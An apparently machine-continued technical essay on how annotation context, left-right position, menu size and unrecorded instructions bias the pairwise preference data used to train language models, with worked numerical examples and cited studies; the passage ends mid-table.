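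Wu's tests of language-model judges come closer to showing that context can change a preference. After a model chose one response, the next message correctly stated its choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, most of them now superseded, the median rate of switching to the other response was 91 percent, even though neither response had changed. A developer who asks a judge for a single verdict adds no such remark, but a hint in the instructions about the expected answer might have a similar influence.

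### Left and right

Every side-by-side comparison puts one response on the left and the other on the right. If annotators favour one side, the result depends on the arrangement as well as on the responses.

Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators have a real preference and 70 percent of them prefer y, which gives 42 votes for y and 18 for y'. The other 40 have no preference and take the response on the left three times out of four. The results then depend on the layout:

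| Position of y | Votes for y from people with a preference | Votes for y from people without one | Total for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 42 | 30 | 72% |
| Right | 42 | 10 | 52% |

This breaks antisymmetry for any function that treats the left response as its first argument. The function would learn from one layout that y beats y' with probability 0.72, and from the reversed layout that y' beats y with probability 0.48. These probabilities add up to 1.20, but antisymmetry requires them to add up to 1.

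Randomising the order restores antisymmetry. If y appears on each side half the time, it wins 62 percent of the votes and y' wins 38 percent. The position effect still pulls the result towards 50 percent, away from the 70 percent found among people with a real preference. A fixed layout would distort the result more. If a company always displayed its newest model's responses on the left, that model would appear better than it is.

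It is less clear how strongly people favour one side when they compare texts. *Aligning to Illusions* cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. But the stockings differed only in position, so the effect should be much smaller when one response is plainly better. Position probably matters most when the responses are close in quality or the annotator is not reading carefully.

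Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing the same annotator a pair in both orders and counting how often the choice stays the same. Language-model judges need the same check because of the order effects that Zhang and colleagues noted.

### Writing the frame into the prompt

Supporters of pairwise preference functions can reply that any frame that affects preferences should be included in the input. If f stands for the question, the instructions and the layout, the function becomes P(y ≻ y' | x, f), which is an ordinary pairwise function with a longer prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues use similar notation when they write an annotator's answer as r(x, c), where c covers timing, framing, order and the wording of the instructions.

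The reply works when the developer has recorded the frame and holds it fixed. In the driving game, the researchers knew which question each person had answered. With the question added to the input, a single function could favour one path for its immediate outcomes and the other for its decisions without contradiction. Adding the missing criterion to the input would likewise remove the cycles from Zhang and colleagues' datasets. If all annotators answer the same question in the same layout, the developer does not need to add either to the input.

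A fixed frame may still be the wrong one. If Tversky and Kahneman had described the programmes only in terms of lives saved, they would have measured the 72 percent accurately and never discovered the 22 percent. The developer faces the same problem when training the policy. Users' prompts don't include an annotation question, so the developer has to decide which question's preferences the policy should satisfy.

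The reply fails when the frame varies and nobody records it. Suppose a company rewords its annotation question halfway through a project, and annotators prefer y to y' 70 percent of the time before the change and 40 percent after it. If the two halves are equal in size and the dataset does not show which wording produced each label, the function can at best learn the average, 55 percent, which is wrong for both wordings.

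Developers can easily save the wording and layout with each label, but they cannot save everything that shapes an annotator's judgment. In work by Lauren Treiman and colleagues, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from them. Annotators can also read the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. Each of them could apply that reading consistently and give the same answers whenever questions are repeated. The dataset would still mix answers to three different questions under one wording, without recording which one each annotator had answered.

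## What happens when annotators see more than two responses at once?

Collecting comparisons two at a time takes many judgments, so some developers show annotators several responses to the same prompt and ask them to rank the set or pick the best. To train a pairwise preference function on these answers, developers have to convert each ranking or pick into pairs. If the larger menu influenced the annotator, the pairs will reflect that influence. The conversion can also misrepresent people whose preferences do not depend on the menu.

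### Turning rankings and picks into pairs

The best-known example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built by fine-tuning GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected rankings of model outputs for this purpose in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each ranking covered 4 to 9 responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. In each pair, the higher-ranked response counts as the winner.

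Pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated, so a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the dataset as separate comparisons. The usual remedy is to put all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and average their losses, so that a prompt with nine responses counts no more than a prompt with four. This does not change the conditions of the judgment, since an annotator who ranks nine responses judges each pair with seven others in view.

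Rankings also rule out cycles within one person's answers. Comparing four responses in pairs takes six separate choices, which can turn out in 64 ways. Of these, 40 contain a cycle, and the other 24 match the 24 possible rankings. A pairwise function trained on rankings can therefore learn a cycle only from differences between rankings.

Asking only for the best response is quicker but gives less information. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used four-way comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time, where random guessing would give 25 percent. Companies can also collect picks from ordinary work, such as when a support agent chooses one of several replies suggested by a language model. The simplest way to convert a pick into pairwise comparisons is to record that the chosen response beat each of the others.

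Studies still vary in how many responses they show at once. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two responses side by side and chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". For *HAF-RM* (2024), a GPT model ranked responses four at a time, because the researchers thought sorting eight at once might be less precise. They divided each set of eight into two groups, had the model rank each group, and then had it rank the top two from each. This finds the best two responses if the judge has one consistent ranking. But if the judge's preferences depend on the menu, the outcome can depend on how the researchers divided the eight.

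Some interfaces ask people to compare whole groups. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for videos of simulated robots. Users see an overview of all the behaviours, sort some of them into two groups, and say which group is closer to what they want. An earlier tool, CLRVis, turned a comparison of m items with n others into m × n pairs, so one judgment about groups of four and five would produce 20 records. These records rank every item in the preferred group above every item in the other, even if the user would have reversed some of those pairs.

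In a simulation study, the new interface raised the trained robots' returns by 69 percent over standard pairwise comparison, and in an expert evaluation it produced 87 percent more preferences. Kompatscher and colleagues regard the overview as useful context that annotators don't get in pairwise comparison. They may well be right for robots, but neither result shows whether people would have judged the same two behaviours differently without the overview.

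### Three similar answers and one different one

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how a larger menu can make a reward model's predictions wrong even when nobody's tastes depend on the menu. In its example, the responses are three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. A model that gives all three responses the same score correctly predicts an even split between "dog" and "cat", but when "feline" is added, it predicts a third each. Dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would divide evenly between "cat" and "feline", so the actual shares would be one half, one quarter and one quarter. The odds of "dog" to "cat" therefore rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

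Their experiment used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, and GPT-4 usually added information about him. The researchers also used GPT-4 in place of human annotators, asking it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer 30 percent of the time and as someone who wanted to learn more 70 percent of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70 percent of cases, both when the menu held one answer from each model and when it held one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

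The researchers trained one reward model on 800 menus of two answers and another on 800 menus of four, then tested both on 1,000 pairs of new answers. The model trained on menus of two predicted about 70 percent of the choices correctly. The model trained on menus of four predicted fewer than half correctly and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The second model failed because the three GPT-4 answers split the vote. Each got about 23 percent of the picks, and the GPT-3.5 answer got 30 percent. Luce's formula, which the researchers used for training, scores each response by its share of the picks, so the GPT-3.5 answer got the highest score.

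In a menu like this, the more popular style gets the lower score whenever its share of the picks is smaller than its share of the menu. Here GPT-4 supplied 75 percent of the answers but received only 70 percent of the picks. The problem is worse when the model already favours the popular style, because more of the answers in each menu are then in that style. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, 60 percent of people preferred one style, and the starting model produced it 80 percent of the time. The policy nearly always gave the popular style after training on pairs, but nearly always gave the other one after training on larger menus.

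Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common approach, which fits a reward model to ordinary pairs and then trains the policy to score well on it. When two responses differ in style, each style makes up half the menu, so the style that most people prefer always gets more than half of the choices.

Near-duplicates can still cause problems when annotators compare only two responses at a time, if the algorithm uses the policy's own probabilities as scores, as inclusive learning does. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a short idea with 10 equivalent wordings to a long one with 100. The policy learns to favor each short wording over each long one by 3 to 2. Adding up all the wordings gives odds of 10 × 3 to 100 × 2, so the policy expresses the more popular idea only 13 percent of the time.

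### Why a pairwise function can make the same mistake

A pairwise preference function can have the same problem even though it does not need Luce's formula. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each pick into several pairs could be more robust, but they warn that this may have other flaws. With the proportions from their experiment, the simplest conversion does not remove the problem.

Suppose that 70 percent of annotators favour the GPT-4 style and choose at random among its three answers, while the other 30 percent choose the GPT-3.5 answer. Each win for the GPT-3.5 answer produces three records of it beating a GPT-4 answer, or 0.30 × 3 = 0.9 records per query on average. Each win for a GPT-4 answer produces only one record of it beating the GPT-3.5 answer, or 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 per query on average. (The records in which one GPT-4 answer beats another do not affect the comparison of styles.)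 A pairwise function fitted to these records therefore assigns the GPT-3.5 style a 0.9/1.6, or 56 percent, probability of being preferred. Luce's formula gives the same figure.

| Records made from each query | GPT-3.5 answer beats a GPT-4 answer | GPT-4 answer beats the GPT-3.5 answer | Learned preference for the GPT-3.5 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner beats every loser | 0.90 | 0.70 | 56% |
| Winner beats one loser, drawn at random | 0.30 | 0.23 | 56% |
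| All pairs from a full ranking | 0.90 | 2.10 | 30% |

Using a single random loser does not help, because a winning GPT-4 answer is paired with the GPT-3.5 answer only a third of the time. Averaging over each prompt does not help either, because every query already produces the same number of records. A full ranking gives the right answer, because 70 percent of annotators place all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer and 30 percent place all three below it, even if they order the three similar answers almost at random.

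Larger majorities take more near-copies to reverse. If a share p of annotators prefers a style with m near-copies on the menu, the single rival gets (1 − p)m records per query and the majority's style gets p. The rival comes out ahead when m exceeds p/(1 − p), so reversing a 70 percent majority takes three copies and reversing a 90 percent majority takes ten.

None of these annotators has context-dependent tastes, so this is not a decoy effect. A full ranking would not correct for a decoy, because the decoy would already have influenced how annotators ordered the other responses.

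Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, describe a more general conversion that accepts pairs, partial rankings and single picks. They use it to compare AI agents, but the arithmetic is the same for responses. For each menu that contains both j and k, they take the probability that j places above k and subtract the probability that k places above j. They then average these differences across menus, using equal weights or weights the developer chooses.

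In the invented case, the GPT-3.5 answer leads each GPT-4 answer by 0.30 − 0.23 = 0.07 in the menu of four, but trails by 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 in a menu of two. Weighting the two menus equally gives an average deficit of about 0.17, which has the right sign but is less than half the true size. The method allows preferences to differ between menus, but the averaging then discards the difference.

### Near-copies in ordinary pairs

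Developers often compare responses that are nearly the same, such as two samples from one model. Choice theorists have long argued that people choose differently between similar options than between dissimilar ones. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu gave the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Most listeners may agree on which is better because the recordings differ in only a few details, but their choices between either recording and something quite different vary with taste.

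In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 1.8 million votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two language models. Between two versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as a Bradley-Terry model would predict from the scores. A predicted win rate of 70 percent becomes 76 percent at this ratio. The ratio was 1.26 between different sizes of one model generation and 1.12 between other models from one company. Visitors also called ties more often between two versions of a model (44 percent of votes) than between unrelated models (35 percent).

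This pattern can arise without menu dependence, because a pairwise preference function can represent it by giving each pair its own probability. In practice, this extra freedom helped little. Bakshi and colleagues tested a version of Zhang and colleagues' vector model and found almost no improvement on new votes. A correction with four to six extra parameters, based on which models were related or how similarly they wrote, did better, mostly because it predicted ties.

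The votes concern models across many prompts, so they do not establish how people compare two responses to one prompt. In a set of human judgments of summaries, the ratio was 1.17 for pairs from the same policy, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

### Does a third response change how people judge the other two?

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to judge the same two model-written responses with or without a third.

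The closest human evidence comes from PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues found that people's ratings of related models tended to rise and fall together. After they removed average differences between models, the correlation was 0.50 for two versions of the same model and 0.14 for unrelated models. If people like or dislike both versions together, near-copies should mostly take votes from each other. They found a clear shift of this kind in people's choices only for Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. Stable individual tastes could explain that shift, just as they explain the votes for "cat" and "feline", so it is not evidence that anyone's judgment of two answers changed.

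A direct test would have to account for how often people change their minds anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response 74 percent of the time when they had first rated it "much better", but only 59 percent of the time when they had rated it "slightly better". The effect of an extra response would probably be easiest to detect among slight preferences, which also change most often without one.

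### Tests on language models

Researchers can test language-model judges much more cheaply than people, since they can ask the same question thousands of times with different menus. The early tests copied the consumer experiments. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, asked models to choose among frying pans, phones, cars and properties described by a price and, typically, a quality rating. They measured how many percentage points the target's share of choices rose when they added a decoy:

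| Model | Tuned to follow instructions | Change when the target was the expensive option | Change when the target was the cheap option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | No | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Yes | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | Yes | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | No | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral | No | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Yes | +24 | −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or strengthens human-like biases. The three clearest increases come from tuned models, but nine of the fourteen changes are negative. A model that chose at random would score −17, because its chance of picking the target would fall from one half to one third. DaVinci's results are therefore close to what random choice would produce. All these models are now long out of date.

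Later researchers used the same idea in other settings. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) applied decoy and compromise tests to language models that imitate individual consumers. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) included a decoy question among tests of eight biases in models with assigned personality traits. Neither paper tests how a judge compares two pieces of text.

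Bakshi and colleagues had eight inexpensive models answer 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Four other models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, acted as judges and picked the best answer from menus of two or three. Some menus of three contained answers from two related models and an outsider. In others, the researchers replaced one of the related models with an unrelated one of similar strength. Under IIA, this replacement should not change the odds of a judge choosing the outsider over the related model that stayed.

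The outsider's odds of being chosen were about 11 percent higher when its two rivals were related, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 52.5 percent. All four judges shifted in this direction. The related answers took votes mostly from each other, as "cat" and "feline" do.

Part of this shift came from pooling the prompts. Two versions of a model tend to do well on the same prompts, so pooled choices can violate IIA even if the judge obeys it on each prompt. When the researchers compared odds within prompts, the average increase fell to about 3 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Two of the judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear increase of about 13 percent, so the third answer probably affected their choice between the other two on a given prompt.

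The opposite happened when Claude Haiku 5.5 judged answers from two sizes of the same model: the larger model took votes from the outsider. This resembles a decoy effect, assuming the smaller model gave worse answers, but it appeared in only one of eight combinations of judge and type of relation.

The judges' pairwise choices also did not predict well how near-copies would split the vote. For three of the four judges, a similarity model fitted to their pairwise choices predicted choices among three answers worse than a model that ignored similarity.

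*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), a larger study, found menu dependence in a different task. It tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each label on a list. The texts included questions from bank customers and news stories. The researchers registered their hypotheses and fixed the labels they would add before collecting the main data. In almost 300,000 calls to the model, they measured how adding a label changed the odds between the right label and the strongest wrong one.

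Every kind of added label changed these odds by more than they normally vary between identical calls. On the two main datasets, the typical shift would move an even choice to between 55 and 63 percent. Even a label from an unrelated subject changed the odds, although it received at most 0.1 percent of the probability.

The changes were mostly in the direction expected from vote-splitting. Adding a label similar to the wrong label lowered the wrong label's probability, whereas a decoy effect would have raised it. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label barely affected the right one, whose average probability fell from 66 to 64 percent. Luce's formula predicted a fall to about 49 percent.

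A wrong label that resembled the right one was the nearest equivalent to a classic decoy. It had no detectable effect when it came last on the list, but moved the odds slightly towards the right label when it came first. Since the result depends on position, it is weak evidence for a decoy effect.

Jev chooses among short labels, and a judge that reads long answers could behave differently. But Jev's sensitivity was not unusual for a language model that reads all the options together. Rajput and colleagues tested a small general-purpose model in the same way and found much larger shifts, enough to move a 50-50 choice to between 67 and 75 percent.

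When Jev instead answered a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the added labels had almost no effect on the ratio between the other two labels' scores. However, the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than when Jev chose from the list. Comparing the labels had made Jev's probabilities depend on the menu, but it had also helped Jev find the right answer.

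## What does a pairwise function learn when its labels depend on context?

The options an annotator saw earlier, the wording of the question and the size of the menu can all affect which of two responses the annotator picks. But a typical dataset records only the prompt, the winner and the loser. A pairwise preference function trained on these records can return only one probability for each pair, so it learns an average over the contexts in which annotators happened to judge that pair.

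### The averaging formula

Suppose annotators compare y with y' 400 times. In 300 comparisons they have just read several rambling answers, and they pick y 80 percent of the time. In the other 100 they have just read several terse answers, and they pick y 40 percent of the time. In total they pick y in 240 + 40 = 280 comparisons, or 70 percent.

If y wins a share q of the comparisons and the function predicts p, the average training loss for this pair is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the function therefore returns 0.70, although annotators do not choose y 70 percent of the time in either context. In general,

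P̂(y ≻ y' | x) = sum over contexts c of w(c | x, y, y') · P(y ≻ y' | x, c),

where the weight w(c | x, y, y') is the share of this pair's comparisons that took place in context c. Here the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the left-hand side the conditional preference distribution. It is the number of times y beat y' in the data, divided by the number of times the two were compared. This definition assumes nothing about how people choose, so it applies to any set of comparisons. Splitting the wins by context gives the formula above.

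The weights come from how the developer collected the data, not from anyone's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the comparison protocol, the annotators' instructions and the set of outputs shown as a kind of "ballot design". But if annotators favour y over y' in every context, no choice of weights can make y' the winner, because an average of numbers above one half is also above one half. The weights can decide the winner only when the favoured output differs between contexts.

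Weights can also differ from one pair to another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts prefer the technical answer to a question 80 percent of the time and other users 30 percent. If the developer assigns prompts at random to equal numbers of experts and other users, the technical answer wins 55 percent of comparisons. If users instead judge answers to their own questions, and 90 percent of those who ask this question are experts, it wins 75 percent.

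Both figures are correct, but for different groups of people. The 75 percent describes the people who tend to ask the question, so it would mislead a developer who wanted to know what a typical patient would prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this confounding, because expertise affects both what people judge and how they judge it. Under random assignment, expertise affects only how they judge, so only ordinary differences in taste remain. A developer who has recorded expertise can adjust for it, but only if both groups had some chance of judging each kind of answer. If no patient ever saw a technical answer, reweighting the experts' labels will not show what patients think of it.

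### Does the function depend on how developers sampled the data?

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model, unlike a reward model, essentially does not depend on the distribution of its training data. In the ideal case, a preference model learns how often a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. They say this frequency does not depend on how developers chose the prompts or which policies generated the responses.

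The averaging formula shows when they are right. If judgments depend only on x, y and y', then P(y ≻ y' | x, c) is the same in every context, so any weighted average of it has the same value. The claim also holds if people differ but a random sample of the same population judges each pair. The weights are then the same for every pair, and the function describes that population, as Munos and colleagues intend.

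The claim fails when a change in sampling changes the weights, which can easily happen when the context consists of other responses. In an annotation session, the earlier options usually come from the same policies as the pair under comparison. The invented annotator chose y 38 percent of the time after pairs in which the more thorough answer was much less clear, and 62 percent after pairs in which it was only slightly less clear. Suppose the current policy writes thorough answers that are mostly hard to read, so that 80 percent of judgments of y and y' follow pairs of the first kind. The function learns that y is preferred with probability 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.62, or about 43 percent. If a later policy writes more readable answers and the proportions reverse, it learns about 57 percent. The change in policy has switched the preferred response from y' to y, even though the prompt, the two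 responses and the annotators are the same.

This matters most when developers alternate between collecting labels and updating the policy. Munos and colleagues expect that developers can keep a preference model from one round to the next and add new data to it, but would have to relearn a reward model. If context affects judgments, the combined dataset mixes labels from the old background with labels from the new one.

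They add that with finite data or an approximate model, the learned function may still depend on the sampling, because it will be more accurate where there are more comparisons. That error shrinks as the data grow and the model improves, but the error from context does not, since more comparisons in the same proportions only estimate the same average more precisely.

A preference model does avoid another kind of dependence, on how often each response is sampled for the training data. Munos and colleagues prove that when no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores change with the distribution of sampled responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. It analyses direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry formula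 to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent reverses how DPO ranks the other two. With the example's utilities, the first response beats the second 49.8 percent of the time regardless of that share, so an ideal pairwise function would return the same figure for either dataset.

### Three consistent rankings and a cycle

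Mixing contexts can also create a preference cycle. Suppose a company sends annotators one of three instruction sheets, which stress clarity, accuracy or warmth, and does not record which sheet each annotator received. All annotators agree once they know what to look for:

- with the clarity sheet, they rank A above B above C;
- with the accuracy sheet, they rank B above C above A;
- with the warmth sheet, they rank C above A above B.

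If each sheet produces a third of the labels for every pair, the function learns a cycle with every link at 2/3, and the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. Other proportions lead to different results:

| Share of labels from each sheet (clarity, accuracy, warmth) | P(A ≻ B) | P(B ≻ C) | P(C ≻ A) | Nash policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
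| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | A only |
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | B only |

Nobody's preferences differ between these rows. An annotator with the clarity sheet ranks A above B above C in all of them. Only the number of sheets of each kind changes, and that may depend only on how many the company printed. The cycle lasts as long as each sheet accounts for less than half of the labels. Once one sheet accounts for more than half, the response ranked first under that sheet beats the other two, and the Nash policy always gives that response.

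The three links in the table add up to 2 in every row. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two links of a three-way cycle, so the sum for a mixture of consistent rankings cannot exceed 2 if the mixture is the same for every pair. A larger sum means that the weights differ between pairs or that some individual judgments are circular even within a context. The datasets that Zhang and colleagues built are an extreme case of differing weights, because the criterion changed from pair to pair. Every link could therefore reach 100 percent, and the sum could reach 3.

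### Hidden context when each response has one score

The best-known analysis of unrecorded context concerns scores, not pairwise functions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects annotators' feedback but is missing from the model's input. Its examples include the annotator's identity, the objective they were asked to apply, and lapses in reasoning. Formally, each response a has a utility u(a, z) in each hidden context z, annotators pick the response with the higher utility, and z has the same distribution for every pair. This is the averaging formula with fixed weights and a consistent ranking in each context, so it covers the three instruction sheets but not the medical experts who choose their own questions.

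When developers fit Bradley-Terry scores to unlimited comparisons of uniformly sampled pairs, the scores provably rank responses by Borda score, or average win rate. A pairwise function also averages over contexts, but it keeps a win rate for each pair instead of reducing them to one ranking, and this can change which response a policy gives. Suppose 55 percent of labels come from a context with the ranking A, B, C, and 45 percent from one with the ranking B, C, A. A beats each rival 55 percent of the time, so the Nash policy always gives A. But B beats A 45 percent of the time and C every time. Its Borda score is therefore (0.45 + 1)/2, or about 0.73, against 0.55 for A, so a policy trained on the scores would give B.

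Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to both methods. No algorithm given only comparisons, however many, can always rank responses by average utility across hidden contexts. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, while a minority need that information badly. Comparisons record which answer each student prefers but not how much the choice matters to them, so a pairwise function cannot learn this either, even though it keeps more of the information in the comparisons.

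In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average utility, but medium ones have the highest Borda score. The utilities in this example imply that medium beats each of the others 50.3 percent of the time, so the Nash policy would also always give medium summaries. Shirali and colleagues show that developers cannot learn average utility from anonymous labels, but that just two labels from the same person allow a partial correction to DPO.

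Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the more harmless one in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer:

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a safe one | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
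|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unmarked | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained models that give each response a range of utilities instead of a single score, and measured how much of the variation the responses explained. In one version this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop correctly shows that something is missing, and the method can detect this without being told what it is. But the combined figure would be hard to interpret without the separate ones, since another version of the model scored only 0.63 on the helpfulness labels alone. The measure also cannot distinguish a second objective from careless annotators.

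None of these models was a pairwise preference function, but the averaging formula implies that one would also blend the two objectives for any pair that annotators judged under both. If annotators judged each pair under only one objective, the result depends on how the model generalises across pairs, which the formula does not determine.

### Different causes, the same probabilities

Context could produce a cycle with every link at 2/3, but so could the three annotators in the example from Munos and colleagues, who each have a different fixed ranking. A population in which every person has the same circular preference and follows it two times out of three would also produce this cycle. Anonymous pairwise labels cannot distinguish these cases, however many are collected, because all three produce the same label frequencies for every pair.

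How the company should respond depends on what caused the cycle. If the instruction sheets caused it, the company should decide which sheet it meant to use. If people have different tastes, it may want to give different users different answers. If individuals' own preferences are circular, neither response would help.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what extra data would narrow the possibilities. For a single pair, they separate three quantities:

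- μ is the average preference, counting a choice of y as +1 and a choice of y' as −1.
- τ is lasting disagreement, measured as the variance between annotators in their own average choices.
- α is the probability that an annotator has no strict preference.

Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. An even split is compatible with τ = 1 (two fixed camps), α = 1 (nobody has a preference) or zero for both (everyone chooses at random). Letting annotators abstain reveals α. Asking the same annotators again reveals τ, because τ/2 equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person changes their answer.

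Repeated questions do not settle whether context caused the cycle, however. In the example with links at 2/3, two anonymous labels for A against B differ with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44 percent, whatever the cause. The causes differ in what happens when the developer controls who answers and in which context:

| Cause of the cycle | Same person, same context | Same person, context redrawn at random | Different people, same context |
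|---|---|---|---|
| Three contexts, and everyone ranks alike in each | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Three kinds of people with fixed rankings | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Everyone circular, with noise | 44% | 44% | 44% |

Differences between instruction sheets look like lasting disagreement between people if each annotator keeps one sheet throughout, and like noise if the sheets change at random between repeats and nobody records the changes. Saravanan and colleagues assume that each annotator has a stable type and that repeated answers are otherwise independent, so their method would misclassify context in both cases.

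### Data that could separate the causes

To tell these explanations apart, developers need to have the same people judge the same pairs repeatedly, while deliberately varying the context and recording it. They need to randomly assign each annotator a sequence of contexts, so that people who prefer A are not concentrated in one context. Each annotator also needs to judge all three pairs in each context, because a choice between A and B alone cannot reveal a cycle. With three pairs, three contexts and two repeats, each annotator makes 18 judgments, preferably spread over several days so that they don't remember their earlier answers.

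Existing data on people fall well short of this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants who repeated their judgments preferred the same response 68 percent of the time overall. The researchers hid the earlier choices, which helps, but they did not vary the context, so the changed answers could reflect noise, weak preferences or whatever else the participants had read. Such data may also be hard for companies to collect at scale, because even a platform with a very large number of comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any single user (*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, 2026).

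Researchers can ask a language model the same question as often as they like. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people in a moral dilemma, American cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They used four wordings of each question, showed each pair in both orders and repeated every combination. Some choices formed a cycle. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

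Their test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Any single set of scores with independent, identically distributed noise satisfies this condition. In nearly all cases, the models violated it by more than sampling error could explain, and significant violations remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. Mixing recorded contexts therefore cannot fully explain these models' violations.

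Chawla and colleagues propose that each model behaves as if it switched between several consistent rankings from one answer to the next. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking, but the number needed varied widely. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, while the jokes required the equivalent of about three. The researchers interpret the mixtures as plural preferences, but some models also required several rankings for city populations, where there is one correct order and values should play no part. Confusion about particular cities seems a likelier cause in that case. Every ranking in the mixture is consistent by construction, so a good fit shows that the data can be explained without circular judgments, but the model may still make them.

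## Does a game-theoretic objective remove menu effects or move them?

An inconsistency in a learned preference function need not reach users, because developers train a policy on that function, and the training objective affects which inconsistencies carry over to the policy. The policy's menu is the set of responses it can give to a prompt, while the annotator's menu is the set of responses on the screen during a judgment. An inferior response can be on either menu without being on the other. Annotators may see it beside two better answers before developers filter it out, or the policy may be able to produce it even though no annotator saw it beside those answers.

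### A decoy on the policy's menu

Suppose a policy can give a target T or a competitor C, and people slightly prefer C. A decoy D then joins the policy's menu. It is much worse than T but only somewhat worse than C. Annotators judge each pair on its own, and their preferences stay the same throughout:

P(C ≻ T) = 0.55, P(T ≻ D) = 0.95, P(C ≻ D) = 0.60.

A Borda score depends on the opponents. If the opponent is T or C with equal probability, and a response ties with itself, T scores (0.50 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475 and C scores (0.55 + 0.50)/2 = 0.525. The order flips when D becomes a third, equally likely opponent:

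| Response | Borda score against T and C | Borda score against T, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.475 | 0.633 |
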